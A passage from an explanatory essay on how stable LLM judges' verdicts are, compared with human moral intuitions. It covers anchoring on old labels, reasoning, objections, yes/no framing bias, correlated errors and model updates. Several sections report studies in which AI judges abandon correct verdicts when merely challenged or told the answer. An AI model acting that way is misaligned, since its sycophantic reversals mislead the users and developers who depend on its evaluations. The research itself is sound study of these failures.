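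The judges didn't know that the old scores were random, so they had some reason to count a failing grade against a text. But a further test with human labels shows that old verdicts can make a judge less accurate. It used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had misclassified about half of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers then attached false labels to the messages that the older model had classified correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

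A warning to disregard such information prevented the second loss but did not reduce the effect on the summary's score. Leaving the old verdict out of the prompt is safer.

### Whether a model defends its own answer

The judges in that experiment could not know who had given the old scores. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested what happens when the earlier answer is the model's own. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, usually with advice from a fictitious second model. The second prompt showed either Gemma's first answer or "xx" in its place.

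Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed roughly 12% of hidden ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, which suggests that Gemma was not simply deferring to whatever answer was in the prompt. On a trivial task, it changed a wrong first answer planted by the researchers 74.5% of the time, so it was not blindly copying either.

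These were factual questions, not grading tasks, but the result resembles self-generated validity, in which people use one answer to produce the next. If model judges do this too, a developer who asks for a second verdict in the same conversation will greatly overestimate how repeatable the first one was.

### Asking for reasons

A model writes its output from start to finish, so its written reasoning can change a verdict only if it comes first. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B judged 299 conversations, then judged them again with instructions to write its evidence and rationale before the label. It gave the same verdict 92% of the time. The reasoning probably accounts for only part of the 8% that changed, because the second prompt also changed the output format and some verdicts would have changed even if the first prompt had been run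 again.

Reasoning can change many verdicts without changing accuracy much. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to analyse the campaign messages step by step, with no old label in the prompt. On the messages that the older model had got wrong, its correct verdicts rose from 48 to 82 out of 222. On the rest, they fell from 167 to 149 out of 219. Overall accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%, although at least 52 of the 441 verdicts had changed. Step-by-step analysis also did not reduce the effect of an old score on the summary, where the drop grew from 0.43 points to 0.63.

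Reasoning may make verdicts less repeatable, because each run can produce a different line of reasoning. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1's verdicts contradicted each other less often when it gave only a label, but far more of them were ties. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, repeating a prompt changed 11.7% of verdicts from the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 and 3.1% from the non-reasoning version. Temperature may explain some of this difference, since the researchers could set it to zero only for models that accept the setting.

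*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that more reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent. Having the judge write its own criteria first helped more, reducing contradictions between the two answer orders by 16%. The paper attributes this to judges applying different standards, without such criteria, to different pairs of answers to the same question.

A judge's verdict does not always follow from its stated reasons. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines claims with mixed evidence on which a judge took one side although it could have given a neutral verdict. When the judges first had to list the evidence for and against, they wrote down the counterevidence on most of these claims but still ruled against it. A judge may have good grounds for rejecting evidence, but having it list both sides does not guarantee a balanced verdict.

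### Objecting to a verdict

*Jagged Judges* also tests what happens when someone disputes the verdict. Nine judges gave verdicts on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a response was safe or whether a text was AI-generated, and then faced up to ten objections in a row. On the five-point scale, a verdict generally counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

| Objection | Yes-or-no verdicts changed after one turn | After ten turns | Five-point ratings changed after one turn | After ten turns |
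|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| An argument credited to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three invented reviewers who disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| A model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline figures are higher. Fixed objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and another model arguing back changed 62% to 91%. Both ranges are across tasks, with results averaged over the judges. The first range matches the yes-or-no results for the strongest fixed objection, the one with three invented reviewers. On one task, a plain counterargument changed only 2% of ratings. The second range counts a verdict as changed if any of three arguing models succeeded, whereas a single model succeeded about half the time.

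The researchers also chose mostly borderline items. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the invented reviewers changed 16% of verdicts instead of 29%. At least one of the arguing models still succeeded on 70% of items in that sample.

Some judges changed their verdicts after objections far more often than others. Averaged over all tasks and objections, GPT-5 kept 42% of its verdicts and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 kept 81%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge when researchers repeated or reordered the material, but it kept only 51% after objections. The three judges that reasoned before answering (Grok and two Gemini models) kept the most verdicts, while Grok without reasoning kept 65%. Reasoning may therefore make verdicts harder to overturn, even if it makes them less repeatable. When detecting AI-written text, however, Grok kept no more of its verdicts with reasoning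 than without it.

### Whether the new verdicts are worse

On the tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes were for the worse when the objections were fixed, rising to 70% when a model argued back. If 30% of yes-or-no verdicts change and 60% of those changes are for the worse, accuracy falls by six percentage points.

The judges may still have weighed the merits, even if most of their changes were for the worse. If a judge is right 75% of the time and abandons verdicts at random, 75% of its changes will be for the worse. If only 60% of the same judge's changes are for the worse, it is abandoning wrong verdicts at twice the rate of right ones.

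Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured the two rates separately. They took multiple-choice questions on which eight models had given an answer and another model had disagreed. In about half of the cases the first answer was right, and in the rest the challenger was. The average results for three ways of presenting the challenge were:

| Presentation | Challenger's answer adopted | When the first answer was right | When the first answer was wrong |
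|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Same reasoning as a user's follow-up | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, adopted the same argument more often as a follow-up than side by side. In every condition, the models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so the challenges improved accuracy in this evenly balanced set. But indiscriminate objections do more harm the more accurate the judge is to begin with. If a user objected to every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 24.3% + 0.2 × 92.9% = 38% at the rates for the blunt sentence. With the answers side by side, it would fall to 66%.

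### Persuasion or compliance

A model judge may change its verdict because an objection is convincing or simply because it was challenged. An objection with no content helps to tell these apart. In *Jagged Judges*, repeating the question unchanged altered about 5.5% of yes-or-no verdicts, a single "Are you sure?" altered 14.0%, and a counterargument altered 19.4%. Expressing doubt therefore added about 8.5 percentage points, and supplying an argument added 5.4 more. After ten turns, "Are you sure?" had changed slightly more verdicts than the counterargument had. Accuracy fell when the judges were asked "Are you sure?", so the changes were not mainly corrections of mistakes.

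The tone of an objection can matter more than its content. Kim and Khashabi challenged models with a different answer and no argument for it. The models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time when the message formally asked them to assess it, and 84.5% of the time when it said only "The answer should be C." The models may have read the blunt version as an instruction, in which case adopting the answer would also be compliance.

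A second control compares good arguments with bad ones in the same style. Adding the challenger's full reasoning to the formal request raised the adoption rate almost as much when the challenger was wrong (29 points) as when it was right (35 points). Some of the wrong arguments were no doubt plausible. When another model graded a sample of the arguments, successful challenges scored slightly higher on average than the answers they replaced, and unsuccessful ones scored lower.

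Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far an objection ought to move a model, because they stated how accurate the adviser was. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. Here that would take it to 37% and reverse the answer. Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the right effect. Even an adviser described as no better than chance usually changed Gemma's answer when its confidence was below 77%, although such advice is worthless. So Gemma clung to an answer it could see but gave criticism too much weight, and when both influences were present, opposing advice changed 39% of its answers, compared with 85% when the first answer was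 hidden.

Studies of judges that compare two answers need a similar control, since any added text might change the verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* uses a neutral note as its control. The odds of a changed verdict were 4.7 times as high with an appeal to popular opinion as with the neutral note, and 3.1 times as high with an appeal to authority.

Kim and Khashabi suggest that developers who handle appeals open a new session and present the dispute as an evaluation. The judge should see the two positions in both orders, to guard against position bias. It also helps to know which verdicts are fragile. In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor of this was disagreement among the nine judges before anyone objected. It worked better than repeating the question to a single judge.

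## Where does the comparison between people and model judges break down?

Most of the evidence so far comes from separate experiments on people and on models, with different questions and different ways of counting a changed verdict. Some researchers have given people and models the same questions, or changed a model's questions in ways known to affect people. The verdicts of people and models sometimes shift in the same direction, but models also react to changes that people ignore.

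### Survey questions with typos

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on five changes that shift people's survey answers, such as asking whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", or reversing the list of options. They applied the changes to questions from a large American opinion survey and asked each model every version 50 times. They also added typos and scrambled the letters inside words, two changes that earlier research suggests don't affect people's answers.

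No model shifted in the same direction as people on all five changes, and every model shifted reliably in response to at least some of the typos and scrambled words. Llama 2 models trained on human feedback reacted less than the untuned versions to the changes that affect people, but more to the typos.

The human results came from older experiments with other questions, so the comparison covers only the direction of each shift, not its size. The models are also long obsolete. Unlike people, they were no more likely to change their answers when uncertain, but more recent judges change their verdicts mostly in close cases. Newer models still show many human biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 of them and found answers that fitted a known bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations, with less bias in larger models.

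### Answering "no" to a question and to its opposite

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In moral dilemmas, people often prefer doing nothing to acting, and the models showed this preference more strongly. In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards answering "no" whichever course of action "no" stood for. Rewording the question could therefore reverse the models' advice.

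This bias probably came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Someone who rates one answer at a time can't see that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question, so human ratings can leave a model with a bias that the raters don't have.

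A model that says "no" might be rejecting the proposal, or it might be biased toward the word "no" or toward that answer's place in the list of options. To separate these possibilities, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models about 20 dilemmas. Huang kept each story the same but varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B.

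With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it took a "yes" than when it took a "no". The word accounted for 70 points and its position for the other 21. With neutral labels and balanced positions, the remaining preference for one kind of verdict was 4 points, no different from chance. Sonnet's "no" therefore reflected the answer format much more than a moral judgement. By contrast, framing effects in people usually involve a new description of the case, which might suggest a different reading of it.

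OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite pattern. Its bias was only 8 points in the ordinary yes-or-no test, but with neutral labels it favoured, by 42 points, whichever option affirmed what the question asked. Huang treats this as a hidden bias that the usual test misses. However, when Huang reworded the reversed question, the 42 points fell to about 12, which could be chance, so some of the hidden bias probably came from the original wording.

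### When people and models react to different details

Some human effects do appear in models. People accept a sacrifice more readily when the harm is impersonal, such as flipping a switch, than when they must push someone, and *A moral Turing test* reports the same pattern in two old GPT-3.5 models.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas, which they altered by spelling out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. All three changes made most models more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts in the same direction. However, spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models and the smallest on people, at 8 points. People shifted more,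 by 12 points, when the victims were family.

A 4-point difference in such a small survey may not be real. Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without reacting as people do when the dilemmas change. That is plausible, but with 20 scenarios a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and most of the correlations they report for individual models are lower. These shifts are also not necessarily errors, since many people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers.

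An apparently larger effect in a model can come from better reasoning. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave language models an experiment that had already been run with people. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them has just performed surgery. The evaluator estimates how likely each is to be the doctor, and also what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The order of these questions affected the estimates of who was the doctor. On a measure from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

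All 210 of Claude's estimates were exactly 100% when the percentages came first, compared with a median of 95% when they came last. The models nearly always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which would mean that whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor. Claude may have drawn the right conclusion from an answer it had already given.

The measure also exaggerates the difference, because it reflects how consistently the answers in one group exceed those in the other, not by how much. A shift of 5 points can therefore score 0.74 when the answers hardly vary. Other standardised measures have the same problem. If a change of wording moves every answer by 5 points, the effect is 2.5 standard deviations for a model whose answers have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.25 for people whose answers have a standard deviation of 20.

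Giving people and models the same wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the questions and scales that people had received, but followed up any refusal with a message asking the model to choose. The paper also acknowledges that the models may have been reacting to an option's position or label.

### Many calls to one model

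Claude's 210 identical estimates contain no more information than one of them. If 210 people gave the same answer, that would show that people generally agree, but 210 calls to one model show only that the model is consistent. More calls measure that model's behaviour more precisely, but they don't show what another model would do.

One advantage of asking a model again is that nothing carries over from the first call. Researchers can sometimes avoid repeating the question at all. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the worse of two wrongs by writing "1" or "2", and read the probability of each digit before the model wrote anything. With people, researchers can only estimate such a probability by asking many times. The method excludes Anthropic's models, for which these probabilities are not available. It also records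 the choice before the model does any reasoning, and reasoning might have changed the choice.

Taking a vote over repeated calls adds little if the calls make the same mistakes. If k votes have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated calls to the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, so five calls are worth only about 1.02 to 1.05 votes. For the MiniMax judges, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, five calls are worth 1.3 to 1.4.

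### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of different models should do better, since each company trains its models differently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven developers on three sets of 1,000 questions. In two of the sets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), they chose between two hypotheses. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given.

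| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Expected accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

On MNLI, the nine model judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. People also share errors, because some questions are hard for everyone, but they share fewer.

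Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Disagreement is still informative, and in the experiments with objections it was the best sign that a verdict would change.

Kohli counts any departure from the human majority as an error, so some of the errors the judges share may not be mistakes. On the questions that all nine judges got wrong, over half of the confusions involved answering "contradiction" too readily, although it was the right answer to only 16.5% of all the questions. The judges may share a stricter idea of what a contradiction is. For a developer who wants to know what people would say, these are still errors. The comparison with the best judge is also slightly biased in that judge's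 favour, because Kohli used the same answers to pick it, but this is unlikely to explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

### Learning from people and from famous cases

The judges' shared training text is a likely reason for their shared errors, and much of that text consists of human verdicts. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text. That text probably includes many discussions of the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, along with reports of how people judge them. A model that condemns pushing the man off the footbridge may be repeating a well-known result. If so, its agreement with people does not independently support their verdict.

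Most philosophers have also read about these cases, so familiarity is not unique to models. But a philosopher may have formed a verdict before reading about them, and researchers can look for people who have never heard of the trolley problem.

New dilemmas help show whether a model's bias depends on remembering familiar ones. Huang recorded a prediction, then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten dilemmas that were not in the original set. The word "yes" lowered its endorsements by 49 points, compared with 40 for the original dilemmas, and the effect of position was almost unchanged (32 and 33 points). Haiku's bias therefore does not depend on having seen a particular famous case before.

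### A judge that changes overnight

Human annotators also change their minds, but a whole group rarely does so on the same day. A company can replace the model behind a service for every user at once, sometimes under the same name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' scores over 25 days in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Scores from Claude and Gemini models stayed closer to their own earlier scores than to another model's scores on the same day. Mistral's scores moved much further, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month.

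*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash's result in one condition fell by 29 percentage points when the model received exactly the same prompts in a later round. Such shifts appear to be uncommon. After the researchers collected the affected data again, only one of 40 comparisons between rounds still showed a clear difference.

Even a deliberate upgrade has unpredictable effects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, while moving from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points on any dataset. Verdicts can change even when accuracy barely does. Two judges that are each right on 85% of yes-or-no questions could disagree on as many as 30% of them. A developer can detect such changes by regularly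 retesting the judge on a fixed set of labelled items, or avoid them by using a saved copy of an open model.

### Why 14% and 21.2% cannot be ranked

When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people the same questions a week apart, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint. When Yorke repeated the standard instructions to GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, 21.2% of outcomes changed. The two figures measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that people are steadier than the judge.

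| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 288 people | One model |
| Items | Six moral dilemmas | About 500 coding and mathematics prompts |
| Answer | One rating from 1 to 7 | Two five-way comparisons, averaged into a win, tie or loss |
| Time between answers | 6 to 8 days | No delay needed, since the model keeps no memory |
| What counts as a change | Crossing the midpoint | Any move between win, tie and loss |

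The last row alone is enough to reverse the ranking. A further 11% of people's ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, the closest equivalent to a tie. Yorke's rule would count those moves as changes too, so people would have changed 25% of their verdicts.

The choice of items matters just as much. Both people and GPT-4.1 changed their verdicts far more often on close cases, and Yorke deliberately compared two closely matched models. The prompt matters too, since GPT-4.1's verdicts were much more repeatable when it gave a label without reasoning.

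The figures for people and models would not be comparable even if both came from moral dilemmas. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, GPT-5.6-Luna changed 14% of its answers, which happens to match the figure for people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about 1%. But these models chose between two fixed answers with no midpoint, and Sonnet's answers, though repeatable, depended heavily on the word "no". Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether wording and order affect models more than people, and the evidence supports that view.

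### What a correct verdict would be

Philosophers disagree about whether a correct verdict on the trolley case states the truth about what the bystander may do or accurately expresses the evaluator's concept. A model judge may instead have to decide whether a proof is valid, whether an output breaks a written policy, or which answer users would prefer.

Copying a human bias can make a model judge more accurate when the target is what people would say. If a developer wants to predict the results of a survey that asks whether something should be "forbidden", a model that shifts with that word as people do will predict better than one that ignores it. But if the developer wants to know whether a proof is valid, any shift with the wording is a fault. Human preferences can also be a doubtful guide to quality. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' preference data, annotators chose the longer answer in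 roughly 70% of the usable comparisons. Longer answers may often have been better, but a judge trained to match those votes could learn to reward length itself.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and validity separately in moral judgement. A model is consistent if reversing the options leaves its verdict unchanged. Its verdicts are valid if, among other things, the model doesn't merely side with the person telling the story and identifies the accepted moral of a fable. Unlike a fable, the trolley problem has no agreed answer, so neither measure can show that a verdict on it is true.

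### One ranking or several

If a model has a view about which of several options is best, its choices between pairs should fit a ranking. When the choices form a cycle, researchers usually assume that the model has one ranking and makes some random errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose instead that a model may have several internally consistent rankings and use different ones for different answers.

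Coherent rankings can combine into a cycle, as in the earlier example of a flawless judge. A model that follows A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds. The same can happen when a group of voters chooses between three candidates.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open language models to compare 50 items in each of four sets, then fitted the choices with statistical models that allowed up to five rankings. One set came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Statistical models with several rankings often predicted choices between unseen pairs better than those with one, especially on the Moral Machine cases. The inconsistencies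 remained when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed, so position bias and wording can't explain all of them.

If it takes several rankings to describe a model's choices, the model does not necessarily have several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models needed more than one ranking there too. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in some rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this confusion when the question is factual and plural values when it is moral, but the statistical pattern is the same. For the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while human choices needed about three. But the human data came from a crowd, so they show that people differ from one another, not that each person has several rankings.

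A single ranking can also produce patterns that look like more than random error, if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose a model judge ranks A above B above C, and chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70%. A single ranking fits these rates if the judge makes more errors on A and C than on the other pairs. The usual statistical model, with one score per item and equal noise, can't produce them because it makes A and C the easiest pair to tell apart. A mixture of rankings can't produce them because C beats A only in rankings where B beats A or C beats B. Those rankings make up at most 20% of the mixture, but C is chosen over A 30% of the time.

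Wasson and colleagues found that a single ranking of moral principles usually explained models' choices better than a mixture of rankings. They had five models compare violations of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, and collected 12 sets of choices from each model. A single ranking that the model followed at least half the time on every pair fitted 36 of the 60 sets, while a mixture of rankings fitted 13. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, both explanations fitted four of the five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the mixture had not fitted any individual set.

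Averaging creates this appearance because it pulls probabilities towards one half, where a mixture fits easily. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds fit one. Any study that pools different prompts before looking for several rankings could be misled in this way. This doesn't refute Chawla and colleagues, who used different models and asked which account predicts better, not whether either fits exactly. They acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce the same data as several rankings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the rankings by other means. A model might also compare different pairs on different criteria, as in the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and detail.

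A good fit to one ranking doesn't show that a model has a moral view. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, the ranking changed or the choices failed the test in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and the second least bad after it. If every pair presents its two principles in the order they appear on a list, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking that matches the list.

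### Whether a model has a standing view

Models seem to have standing views on many moral dilemmas, if having a standing view means tending to give the same verdict when the question is asked in equivalent ways. Huang had each model rate the options on scales with different lengths, directions and wordings. On an overall scale from −1 to 1, ratings from equivalent versions typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21, while ratings for different dilemmas were spread across the whole range.

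When models explained in their own words what they would do, and another model classified the decision, the results matched the ratings closely (a median correlation of 0.87). The two classifier models agreed on 99.3% of the answers. Each rating and each explanation came from a fresh call, so the model could not have adjusted one to fit the other, as a person might to look consistent. The close match is therefore better evidence of a stable view than researchers can usually get from people. It also suggests that much of the bias towards "yes" or "no" arises when a model has to turn its leaning into a required answer. The bias was largest on dilemmas where the model had no clear leaning and disappeared where it had a strong one.

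The evidence is weaker for finer questions. Models' rankings of moral principles changed when the options swapped positions, and Ford and colleagues found that no single set of dollar values could reproduce a model's answers to both kinds of price question. People's choices also form cycles, mostly among options they value about equally, but Ford and colleagues note that clear cycles are rare once researchers allow for noise. That research tests the order of people's preferences, not exact amounts, so it doesn't show that one set of dollar values would fit people's answers either.

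A model can therefore have a settled view on one dilemma and construct its verdict on another, much as people seem to. But a model's settled view belongs to a particular version and may disappear when the company replaces that version. Having a view in this sense also doesn't imply that the model understands the case or has good reasons for the view.

### Whether the sceptic's argument applies to judges

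The sceptical argument about intuitions starts from the claim that irrelevant factors change verdicts, which is clearly true of model judges too. The next step is that we can't tell which verdicts these factors change. This applies much less to model judges than to people, because a developer can give the judge every item again with the wording, order and labels changed, and set aside the verdicts that change.

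Most developers would also accept that verdicts need independent support, since they already check judges against human labels or known answers. A judge known to be wrong 10% of the time may be good enough for them, but a philosopher who relies on a verdict about a single case needs that verdict to be right.

The argument has more force when the judge decides something that nobody can check, such as whether an AI's moral advice is sound. If the judge makes the same error under every wording, rerunning the prompt will not reveal it, and eight more model judges will often make it too. A philosopher can at least ask colleagues. Philosophers read one another's work, so their errors may also overlap, but probably less than those of models trained on much the same text.
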